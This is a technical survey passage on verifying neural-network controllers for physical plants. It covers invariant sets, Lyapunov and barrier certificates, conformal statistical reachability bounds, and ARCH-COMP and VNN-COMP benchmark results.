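A tool that mixes concrete and symbolic steps has to record which earlier set each set was computed from. If a jump from step 10 to step 20 ends inside S(10), the containment can be used in the proof, because the query covered every starting state in S(10). The sets for steps 11 to 19 must then also be computed from S(10). CLIPPER, from Akinwande and colleagues, also mixes the two kinds of step, so it would need such a record if its specifications didn't all end at a fixed step.

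The same caution applies to backward analysis. Rober and colleagues prove that a backward search can stop once a computed set lies inside an earlier exact set, and in practice the only exact set is the target, which here is the unsafe set. Their quadrotor test and DRIP's robot test both met this condition at the first backward step, so in both cases everything outside the unsafe set is invariant.

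### Contraction against slack

Containment requires the loop to contract by more than the slack that the analysis adds. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), and the tool adds slack of up to e on each side, so a half-width of r becomes 0.8r + e. Starting from [−1, 1]:

- With e = 0.1, the next set is [−0.9, 0.9]. It lies inside the first, and the proof is complete after one step.
- With e = 0.3, the half-widths are 1.1, 1.18, 1.244 and so on, approaching 1.5. No set ever fits inside an earlier one, although the real loop never leaves [−1, 1].

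More steps don't help here, because after any number of steps the set fits inside [−1, 1] only if e/(1 − 0.8) ≤ 1, that is, e ≤ 0.2. Starting from a larger set can help. With e = 0.3, the interval [−2, 2] maps into [−1.9, 1.9], so the proof succeeds if all of [−2, 2] is safe. If unsafe states begin at 1.4, no interval centred on 0 is both large enough and safe. Enlarging the set also doesn't help when the slack is proportional to the set's size.

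### Loops that settle near the target

A trained controller rarely brings the plant to rest exactly at its target. Suppose the target is 0 and the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.02, which settles at 0.1. The interval [−0.05, 0.05] is not invariant, since the state 0.05 moves to 0.06. An invariant interval centred on the target must have a half-width of at least 0.1. With slack of 0.01 per step, this minimum rises to 0.15.

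Contraction pulls in the edge of a set by an amount proportional to its width, here 0.2r, while the offset and the fixed slack stay the same size. Near the target, contraction becomes too small to outweigh them. A disturbance at every step has the same effect, as does a controller that makes the plant circle the target without settling. If the specification allows only a small region around the target, that region may be too small to contain an invariant set that the tool can verify.

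The direction of approach also matters. If this loop starts between 1 and 2, the computed sets move towards 0.1 but never fit inside one another, even without slack. In that case, the tool has to pick a candidate set around the resting point, prove that it is invariant, and show that the reachable set enters it. The candidate can come from simulation, because a bad one makes the check fail but can't make the check unsound.

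### Checking the boundary

For a plant that moves continuously, the tool only has to check the boundary of the candidate set. By Nagumo's theorem, a closed set is invariant, meaning no trajectory that starts inside can leave, if the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary. The tool therefore doesn't have to follow any trajectory over time.

*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) turns this into an exact test for linear plants under ReLU control. Within each polytope where no neuron switches, the outward speed across a facet is linear plus a constant, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm finds the polytopes that touch the boundary of the candidate set, which may have holes cut out for obstacles, and checks every corner. The test always either proves that the set is invariant or finds a corner that shows it isn't.

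On a robot with two state variables, the check took 28 seconds for a network with 32 hidden neurons and 4,541 seconds for one with 512, using a 2016 laptop. More state variables raise the time much faster. For a chain of wagons joined by springs, with 16 hidden neurons throughout, the results were:

| State variables | Linear pieces | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 6 s |
| 4 | 253 | 62 s |
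| 6 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

These are the times taken to run the check, which could not have succeeded. The candidate set includes states in which a wagon is at its furthest allowed position and still moving outward, so no controller could make the set invariant.

Nagumo's condition also assumes continuous feedback. Suppose x changes at the rate u and the controller computes u = −3x. At both ends of [−1, 1], x moves inward. But if the controller updates only once a second, then starting from x = 1 it holds u = −3 for the full second, and x ends at −2, outside the interval.

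### Invariant boxes and polytopes

Embedding systems, which track the lower and upper limits of a box, make the boundary check very quick. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) evaluates the embedding system once for a candidate box. If no lower limit is falling and no upper limit is rising, the box is invariant. Simulating the embedding system forward then gives a nested series of smaller invariant boxes, and every trajectory from the first box converges to the innermost one. Simulating it backward gives larger invariant boxes until the condition fails.

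However, boxes suit few mechanical plants. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, point out that no box around the origin can be invariant for a double integrator. At the corner where position and velocity are both at their upper limits, the position is still increasing, whatever the controller does. An invariant polytope for such a system therefore needs some facets that are tilted relative to the axes.

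The 2023 method does this by changing coordinates, usually to ones in which the linearised loop's variables don't affect one another. Its test has two vehicles with eight state variables in total. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and a simple formula steers the follower. The leader settles about 0.01 from its target, so Harapanahalli and colleagues centred the candidate set on the resting point they found by simulation. Verifying one set took 0.38 seconds, and verifying all 93 nested sets took 40.28 seconds.

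In that first set, the leader is within 0.06 of its resting position, while the obstacles the network learned to avoid are several units away. The proof shows that the vehicles stay in the set once they reach it, but not that they reach it safely. A finite-horizon analysis would have to cover the approach. If the last set it computes lies inside the invariant set, the two proofs together cover all time.

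Harapanahalli and Coogan add facets instead. For the double integrator with position p, velocity v and u = −2p − 3v, an example is the box where p and v both lie between −1 and 1, cut by the constraint that p + v also lies between −1 and 1. Where p = 1, v is at most 0, so the position can't increase. Where v = 1, p lies between −1 and 0, so v decreases at a rate of at least 1. Where p + v = 1, the sum decreases at a rate of 2. The opposite facets are symmetric, so the polytope is invariant. To check such sets automatically, the method treats p + v as an extra state variable, which turns the polytope into a box again. It then uses the known relation between the three variables to tighten the bounds on each face.

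Because this check is a single calculation, it can run during training. The training loss can penalize every facet that the bounds allow the state to cross, which pushes the network towards a controller that makes the chosen polytope invariant. Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a shared controller with three layers of 32 neurons for a platoon of vehicles, with disturbances of up to 10% in each vehicle's acceleration. Training, including setup, took 43 seconds for 8 state variables and about 25 minutes for 56.

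The training for the platoon rewarded only invariance, so the result is weak evidence about controllers that must also perform a task well. On a segway with three state variables, the network also had to imitate an existing controller. Training and setup took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of the set. But the certified set had about a hundredth the volume of FI-ODE's, partly because the new method can't adjust the polytope's shape during training.

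### Cells that stop spreading

A tool can also search for an invariant set without guessing its shape. It divides the state space into a grid, marks the cells that the starting set touches, and repeatedly marks every cell that the loop might reach from a marked one. The grid is finite, so the marking must stop. If the loop cannot leave the grid from any marked cell, the marked cells form an invariant set.

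*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* applies a similar search to the taxiing aircraft, starting from anywhere within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading. It computes which cells are occupied at each time and stops when the set of cells no longer changes. This took 22 seconds of simulated motion with one-step analysis and 26 with two-step analysis. Because the two-step queries start from whole cells, an unchanged set proves that the model stays within those cells at all later times.

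Rounding to cells is more harmful over unlimited time, because even a computed set that spreads slowly eventually crosses the grid. This is why one-step analysis proved no cell safe for the braking car. Rounding also cancels the small loss of speed at each update, so the computed set advances until it reaches the obstacle, even if it starts from the cell with the lowest speed and the greatest distance from the obstacle. Two-step analysis proves that cell safe.

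### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate is a function whose values prove a property of the loop. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step, so V(F(x)) < V(x). The states with V at or below some level form an invariant set, provided the whole set lies in the region where the condition holds. A barrier function B only has to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. It is at most 0 on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set, and if B(x) ≤ 0 then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

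All these conditions concern a single step, so no error accumulates. But they must hold over a whole region, which is usually much larger than any one reachable set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the plant, the controller and the certificate into one graph and uses α,β-CROWN to bound the condition. The verifier's branch-and-bound search can process tens of thousands of subregions at once. Li and colleagues write that older approaches, such as general-purpose logical solvers and mixed-integer programs, scale poorly, and that some work only for polynomials or fairly shallow ReLU networks.

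The resting point itself causes trouble, because V(F(x)) − V(x) is zero there and no amount of splitting can prove it negative. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. One of their examples, with two state variables between −2 and 2, checks that

V(F(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶

This means V(F(x)) is below 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, which has the same form as the width recursion. V must decrease wherever it is at least 10⁻⁵, so the proof shows that trajectories get close to the resting point, but not that they reach it. An offset between the resting point and the target has a larger effect. For the loop that settles at 0.1, the function V = x² increases at every state between about −0.011 and 0.1. The certificate must therefore be centred on the true resting point or exclude a region around the target.

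Someone also has to find the certificate, commonly by training it as a second network together with the controller. The verifier looks for states that break the condition, and training continues on those states until the verifier finds none. Jouret and colleagues object that if this process finds no certificate, the reason may be that none exists or that training missed it.

Certificates for drones have become a standard test for network verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a shallow ReLU controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function. A harder version adds a second network that estimates the state from sensor readings. The competition instances cover only random parts of the region, sized to fit the time limit, so solving all of them would not prove the controller stable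 over the whole region.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) bounds, from inside and outside, the set of states from which some allowed sequence of control inputs can satisfy the constraints forever. It considers plants whose model includes a neural network that corrects a simpler set of equations. The method divides the possible inputs into finitely many groups and tests one representative of each. If the plant starts outside the outer bound, no controller can keep it safe, so no certificate for a particular controller can include that starting state.

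## Statistical bounds from simulated trajectories

The tools described so far compute bounds for every state in a set, and most of them lose precision when they pass that set to the next step. An alternative is to simulate many trajectories of the closed loop and build a set that contains a new trajectory with a stated probability, such as 99.99%. Each simulation tracks a single exact state, so no sets need to be enclosed between steps, and neither wrapping nor dependency loss occurs. The method also works when the plant's equations are unknown, as long as a simulator can produce trajectories, even if it contains look-up tables or proprietary code.

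### Ranking the scores

The standard technique is conformal prediction. Each trajectory gets a score that measures how far it strays from some prediction. The user draws K calibration trajectories independently from one distribution and sorts their scores. A new trajectory from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in one of the lowest r places with probability r/(K + 1). Now choose

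r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score then exceeds the r-th smallest calibration score with probability at most ε. With 99 trajectories and ε = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the prediction, although a poor prediction gives large scores and so a loose set.

The rank r can't exceed the number of trajectories K, so a guarantee with probability 1 − ε requires K to be at least 1/ε − 1. The minimum is 19 trajectories for a 95% guarantee and 9,999 for 99.99%, regardless of the number of state variables or time steps.

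However, ε is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) notes that for one fixed calibration set, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters r and K + 1 − r. With 9,999 trajectories and ε = 0.0001, the bound is the largest score. For about 37% of such calibration sets, new trajectories exceed the bound more than once per 10,000 runs on average, and for about 14%, they exceed it more than twice. About 69,000 trajectories are needed to be 99.9% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

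### One score for the whole trajectory

A trajectory with 12 state variables and 100 time steps consists of 1,200 numbers, and the set must bound all of them. One option is to compute a separate conformal bound for each number. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so it stays at or below ε if each bound fails with probability at most ε/1,200. For ε = 0.0001, the formula above gives about 12 million trajectories. An earlier method by Hashemi and other colleagues had a stricter condition and needed 24 million.

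The 2024 method uses one score for the whole trajectory, which is the largest of its scaled errors:

R = max(α₁|e₁|, α₂|e₂|, …, α₁₂₀₀|e₁₂₀₀|)

If R is at most R*, then every error eⱼ is at most R*/αⱼ in size. A single ranking therefore covers all variables and steps, and 9,999 trajectories are again enough. The scaling factors αⱼ let the bound be wide where errors are usually large and narrow elsewhere.

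Separate bounds can also make the set too wide. If the same few trajectories break all 1,200 bounds, the overall failure rate is only ε/1,200, far below what the user asked for. If the errors are independent, the union bound barely widens the set, but it still requires millions of samples.

### A learned surrogate plus a margin

To get a set for all starting states, Hashemi and colleagues train a neural network, the surrogate, to predict the whole trajectory from its starting state in one pass. They then use a sound network verifier to bound the surrogate's output over the whole starting set, and widen the resulting output set by the conformal margin, which is calibrated on new trajectories.

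Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and ends at half its starting value, plus noise. A surrogate that predicts exactly half the starting value gives the set [−0.5, 0.5]. A margin of 0.05 widens this to a final set of [−0.55, 0.55]. The prediction never feeds back into the network, so its errors don't compound from step to step.

Training usually minimises the average squared error, which can be low even when a few predictions are very bad. Those predictions determine the margin, so Hashemi and colleagues instead train the surrogate to reduce a high quantile of the score.

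Their largest test is a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a neural controller, followed for 100 steps, or 5 seconds. Six of the variables start anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The plant resembles the ARCH-COMP quadrotor, on which every tool in the comparison with CLIPPER failed. With 20,000 calibration trajectories, the method produced a 99.99% set, and all 10,000 test trajectories lay inside it. Training took 124 minutes. Bounding the surrogate, with the starting set split into 64 pieces, took 160 seconds.

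That set may be quite loose. In another quadcopter test, the set contained all 10,000 test trajectories, even though its margin, calibrated for 70%, covered the prediction errors of only half of them. The margin covered fewer than intended because the test runs had more noise than the calibration runs. A trajectory only has to be close to something in the surrogate's set, not necessarily its own prediction, and the verifier's bounds on the surrogate enlarge the set further. On a two-variable plant with 400 pieces, coverage was much closer to the calibrated level, with 96.3% of test trajectories inside a set calibrated for 95%.

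*PCA-DDReach*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh), reduced both kinds of slack. The first change replaces the large surrogate with many small ones, each of which predicts a short segment of the trajectory directly from the starting state. In the quadcopter tests, these networks had only 24 hidden neurons each, so the verifier could compute each network's output set exactly.

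The second change is to the margin's shape. The 2024 margin is a box centred on zero error with sides parallel to the axes. The new one is centred on the average error and aligned with the errors' principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most and least. For example, if two errors each range from −1 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, an axis-aligned box around them has an area of 4, while a box turned by 45 degrees has an area of 0.4.

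On the earlier quadcopter problem, this gave tighter sets. The method also handled much longer horizons:

| Plant | State variables | Steps | Guarantee | Calibration trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter flying to several goals | 12 | 500 to 5,000 | 99.99% | 20,000 |
| Car powertrain with three modes | 27 | 4,000 | 95%, allowing for some change in deployment | 10,000 |

The time steps are very short, so these step counts cover only 5 seconds for the quadcopter and 2 seconds for the powertrain. For the quadcopter, computing the exact sets took about 0.03 seconds per step, and computing the margin took about two minutes in total.

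If the unsafe set is known in advance, counting failures gives a similar guarantee without building a reachable set. After 30,000 independent runs without a violation, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A reachable set is more useful when obstacles change, because the same calibration works for all of them.

### When deployment differs from the simulator

The ranking argument requires the new trajectory to come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. Hashemi and colleagues relax this by assuming a limit τ on the total variation distance between the simulation and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If τ is 0.225 and the score exceeds the margin with probability 0.005 in simulation, the probability in deployment is at most 0.23. A 77% guarantee in deployment therefore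 requires a margin calibrated for about 99.5% in simulation.

They tested this on an unstable two-variable oscillator, with about 38% more noise in deployment than in simulation. The corrected set contained 95.9% of the deployed trajectories. An uncorrected set calibrated to contain 77% of trajectories contained only 56.5%.

The correction is of little use for very strong guarantees because it requires τ to be smaller than ε. For a 99.99% guarantee, the shift must be less than 0.0001, but a 20% increase in the variance of the powertrain's noise required an allowance of 0.04.

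The user also has to know τ. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 trajectories, which is possible when the "deployed" system is a second simulator. With that many trajectories from a real system, the user could calibrate on them directly, without the correction.

### Margins around a step-by-step analysis

Conformal bounds can also cover just the part of the loop that a sound tool can't handle, such as a camera. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) train small networks to imitate each image-based controller using the plant's state instead of the image, while keeping the networks' Lipschitz constants low. POLAR then computes reachable sets for the small networks, and a conformal margin accounts for the difference between each small network and the original controller.

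The margin can bound either the distance between the two controllers' trajectories or the difference between their commands. Geng and colleagues compared both with a purely conformal method, using 60 trajectories per region of starting states and a 95% guarantee. The table shows the share of safe starting cells that each method verified, with simulation as the reference:

| Task | Conformal only | Trajectory margin | Command margin |
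| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cartpole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

For each method, at least 97.9% of the cells classified as safe were safe in simulation. The trajectory margin probably does better because the method adds it to sets POLAR has already computed. The tool has to treat the command margin as a new disturbance at every step of the loop, so its effect can accumulate.

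*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method in which error still accumulates this way, but which aims to start from tighter bounds. A network estimates the plant's position from sensor data, and the margin bounds the estimation error. That error often depends on where the plant is. For example, a racing car's laser scanner is less reliable near a corner, so a single bound for the whole run would have to be wide enough for the corner even where the scanner is more reliable.

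The method therefore divides the state space into regions and gives each its own bound. The failure probabilities of the regions must add up to at most ε, so the method again uses a union bound, but over up to nine regions instead of 50 or 90 time steps. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries, giving extra weight to early steps because errors there have longer to grow. The tool Verisig then computes reachable sets with these bounds.

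Geng and colleagues compared this with a strong baseline that scores whole trajectories and optimises how the bound varies over time. For a mountain car with a camera and a neural controller, the widths of the reachable sets over 90 steps added up to 4.36 with seven regions and 5.51 with the best time-based bounds. With only two regions the total was over 9, so the division has to be fine enough. For the racing car, which has a simple steering rule instead of a neural controller, the two methods gave almost the same total area over 50 steps, 2.456 and 2.469 square metres.

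Both analyses require a lot of computation. The best mountain car result took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the baseline, because a set that overlaps several regions splits into branches that Verisig has to follow separately. The racing car analysis took over 200 hours, even though the tool merged similar branches to keep within a cap of 300 per step. A cap of 25 reduced the time to 49 hours but increased the area to 3.885 square metres. Statistical bounds thus make the camera tractable, but the rest of the loop is still difficult to analyse step by step.

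### A random start and every start

A conformal guarantee applies to a randomly drawn starting state. Suppose six variables vary at the start, and the loop crashes from every state in one corner of the starting box. If that corner is a fifth as wide as the box in each variable, it takes up 0.2⁶, or 0.0064%, of the box. With uniformly random starts, a set can then contain 99.99% of trajectories and miss every crash, even though the system will crash every time an operator starts it in that corner.

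The conformal bound of Geng and colleagues doesn't imply the claim in their 2023 theorems that, with 95% probability, the widened set contains everything the image controller can reach from the starting region. Suppose the small network imitates the controller badly for 2% of the starting states. With 60 trajectories, the margin is the third-largest score, so it is large enough for those states only if at least three of the 60 samples start there. This happens about 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, the set may leave out states that the controller can reach, although the guarantee for a random start still holds. Geng and colleagues do acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

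A guarantee for every starting state requires some knowledge of how the loop behaves between the sampled ones. For this, ε-RandUP, the convex-hull method of Lew and colleagues, uses the loop's Lipschitz constant L. It pads the convex hull of the simulated end states by a fixed distance. Under the conditions given earlier, with high probability, the padded hull contains the end state of every trajectory from the starting set.

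On a double integrator over nine steps, the hull of 1,000 samples stayed close to the true set. Reach-LP's sets became looser over time, even when the starting set was split into 16 pieces.

The number of samples now depends heavily on the dimension. The 1,400 samples mentioned earlier are enough for a starting square of width 0.5. The formula requires over 100 billion samples to reach the same accuracy for a six-dimensional box of that width, because random samples rarely land near any given boundary point in six dimensions.

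The guarantee also depends on L being correct. Lew and colleagues set L = 1 in this experiment because the controller stabilises the loop, but a stable loop can still increase the distance between two states at first. On the same plant, the controller u = −p − 1.5v brings every state to rest in two steps, yet the first step can multiply the distance between two states by 1.25. Lew and colleagues also show how to estimate L for a ReLU network by sampling its slope. That estimate is guaranteed only if every region where no neuron switches contains a sample, so sampling can miss a small region here too.

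### Realistic simulators and simplified models

One reply to these objections is that even a sound proof applies only to the equations, which may not match the physical system. A 99.99% statistical guarantee about a detailed simulator may be more useful than a proof about a model that leaves out sensor noise, friction or the time between control updates. For the cart on a spring (TORA), changing only the time model reversed the result.

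Sound tools also cannot give a useful answer for some realistic models. Hashemi and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every variable of the quadcopter at every step. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the set of all reachable states is unbounded. A sound tool could give a bounded set only by assuming a limit on the noise, but a bounded set can contain 99.99% of trajectories without that assumption.

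The reply is strongest for systems that start from typical states and can tolerate a known failure rate. It is weaker when someone can choose the starting state, or when the failures that matter are rarer than ε. It also requires the simulator to be realistic about rare events, which are usually the hardest to check against real data. A simulator that reproduces ordinary flights accurately could still be wrong about the one flight in 10,000 that determines whether the guarantee holds.

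## How large a system current tools can verify

Statistical bounds have covered a 27-variable powertrain over thousands of short time steps. Sound proofs cover smaller systems. The best yearly record of the systems they can handle is ARCH-COMP, the friendly competition that supplied many of the test problems above.

### Twelve problems on one server

The competition's first edition for neural network controllers had three tools and five problems (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). By 2024 there were 12 problems, and the organisers have kept the same 12 since. Five tools took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). Four of them returned in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

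According to *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), each team submits its tool in a software container with everything it needs to run. The organisers run all the containers on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. The teams choose the problems together, and each team sets its own tool's parameters for each problem. Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is to show what the tools can do rather than rank them, and that the choice of problems may favour some tools.

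Some problems come in several versions, so there are 23 specifications in total. In 2026, the tools proved 14 and found violations of 7. CROWN-Reach settled all 21 on its own. Only spacecraft docking and CartPole remained unresolved.

The table gives times in seconds for the three tools that model sample-and-hold control. A dash means the tool gave no definite answer. An asterisk marks a false specification, and its time is how long the tool took to find a violation.

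| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | – | 67 | 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller* | 4 | 20 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
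| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | – | – | – |
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – |

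The airplane also has 12 state variables, but JuliaReach only showed that it violates its specification, which takes a single bad trajectory. JuliaReach started from one corner of the initial set and found a violation within seven control periods. The quadrotor is therefore the only 12-variable plant here for which a tool has proved that the specification holds from a whole set of starting states.

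The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous feedback, so its times are for different control loops from those the other tools verified. It verified car following in 0.1 seconds, the sigmoid and tanh versions of TORA in 0.04 seconds each, and the robust navigation controller in 33 seconds. Its result for attitude control is unclear, because Sasaki and colleagues report a violation in their table but say in their text that the property was verified.

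The remaining eight questions come from VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses nine small networks to advise the pilot to climb or descend. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety in three and found violations in the other five, each in under 0.4 seconds. However, the original problem lets the pilot choose among several accelerations after each piece of advice. The tools check only one choice per step, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, so the safety proofs don't cover every sequence of choices.

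### Networks in the loop and on their own

No controller in ARCH-COMP has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The airplane's network has the most inputs (12), and the VerticalCAS networks have the most outputs (nine), with one score for each possible advisory.

The networks in VNN-COMP 2026, the competition for single networks, are much larger. The table shows five of its problem sets, using figures from Ladner and colleagues. A tool settles a question by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

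| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Questions settled by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generating images of a road obstacle | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

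In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. The largest network entered, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs.

Part of the difference in size comes from repeating the controller. The docking controller has two layers of 256 neurons, or about 68,000 parameters, so 40 linked copies have 2.7 million. That is about the size of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, for which α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the verification queries with a limit of 100 seconds each. The length of the chain therefore can't fully explain why docking is still unsolved.

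The input sets also differ in size. Image classifiers are often checked against only tiny changes to each pixel, such as 1/255 of its range, while the docking spacecraft can start anywhere in a square 36 units wide, at a range of velocities.

A better verifier for single networks may not be enough to improve closed-loop verification. CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, where CORA came sixth. Yet CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach.

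The control certificates in the table also concern closed loops. Verifying one means checking whether its single-step conditions hold throughout a bounded state space, which avoids long horizons. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates valid and six invalid. But the plants have at most six state variables, so this approach has not yet led to benchmarks with larger plants.

### The quadrotor

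The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. Its three position variables and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at 0. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, after its developers split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. They cut each position range into eight parts but left two of the three velocity ranges whole. Position affects later motion only through the controller, because the equations of motion don't depend on it. The choice of cuts therefore suggests that loose bounds on the controller caused much of the difficulty, although narrower position ranges also tighten the altitude bounds directly.

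JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers shrank each of the six ranges to [−0.004, 0.004]. This made each range 100 times narrower, so the verified set has a trillionth of the original volume. The run took about 10 seconds, and at that speed, covering the whole starting set with pieces of this size would take about 300,000 years of computing. JuliaReach may be able to verify somewhat larger pieces, but no plausible increase in computing power would make this approach practical.

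CORA's success may also depend on the test conditions. In the discrete-time comparison with CLIPPER, CORA verified neither the quadrotor nor attitude control. Those tests used forward Euler steps and different hardware, and the published results don't show which difference mattered.

### Spacecraft docking

Docking looks easier. One spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds, and the plant is linear with four state variables. Its speed must never exceed

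0.2 + 2n × (distance to the other spacecraft), with n = 0.001027

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. But the specification doesn't affect the reachable sets, and CORA's sets grow out of control while simulated trajectories appear stable. The plant's linear equations should add little error, so most of the growth probably comes from bounding the controller over such a wide range of positions and velocities.

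A narrow safety margin adds to the problem. Both position variables start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. The highest starting speed is √(0.28² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.396. At the nearest starting position, (70, 70), the distance is about 99, so the speed limit is about 0.403. The fastest start from there is only about 0.007 below the limit, so a box that is 2% too wide in both velocities contains a violation.

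JuliaReach proved the specification in 7 seconds after its developers halved the velocity ranges. This change lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 and so raised the smallest margin to 0.205, about 28 times its earlier value. The specification was just as nonlinear in this test, so nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the earlier failure. The smaller set probably helped by tightening the bounds on the controller and leaving more room for error.

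### Navigation and training for verifiability

In the navigation problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal region after 6 seconds. The standard and robust controllers both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, which required repeated splitting, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one.

The difference comes from training. The standard controller learned from individual states. For the robust controller, the training algorithm replaced each state with a small set of possible states, computed the network's response to the whole set, and used that response to adjust the weights. This favours networks whose outputs vary little across a set and are easier to bound.

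The robust controller was also easier for other tools to verify. CROWN-Reach verified it six times as fast as the standard controller, and JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the robust one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV could also verify only the robust one in 2025. The competition doesn't measure whether the robust controller performs worse in other ways, such as taking a longer path.

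Training for verifiability can make a network of a given size easier to verify, but results from image classifiers suggest that larger networks are still harder to verify. One VNN-COMP problem set comes from six networks trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 verification questions about each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. On one CIFAR-10 network, it timed out on 6.6% of the questions. A wider version of that network classified slightly more images correctly (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but the share of timeouts rose to 14.3%, and the share of images with a proof of correct classification fell from 66% to 60%.

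### What limits scale

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty in these results. Both open problems have four state variables, while JuliaReach verifies the six-variable car-following problem in half a second. Extra variables matter most when a tool has to split the starting set, as CROWN-Reach did for the quadrotor. Interval methods have handled plants with 200 or more variables, but with simpler dynamics.

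Network size is also a poor predictor of verification time. CORA takes 8 seconds to verify the unicycle's controller, which has 500 hidden neurons, but 412 seconds to verify the standard navigation controller, which has only 128.

The effect of the horizon is harder to judge. Tools verified all three problems with 50 control steps, but the next longer problem, CartPole, has 500 steps and also an unusually strict target. The practical limit for plants of this kind could be anywhere between 50 and 500 steps.

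The width of the starting set has the clearest effect. JuliaReach failed to verify the quadrotor and docking systems until its developers shrank the set, and CORA likewise verified CartPole only with a smaller set. This fits the width recursion, and it means that a result such as "verified for 12 state variables" is hard to interpret without the size of the starting set.

All the times also depend on manual tuning. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for every problem. JuliaReach's developers set one error tolerance to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums and 0.5 for docking, and chose by hand how to split several starting sets. The published times don't include this work. On car following, CORA took 3 seconds with its developers' settings and 60 seconds with the coarser setting in the CLIPPER comparison. The hardware and the model of time also differed, so tuning may explain only part of the difference.

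### Progress since 2024

In 2024, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to tenfold on TORA in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*. The outcomes have barely changed since then. In 2025, the returning tools settled one more question, with a proof by CORA. In 2026, they settled essentially the same questions.

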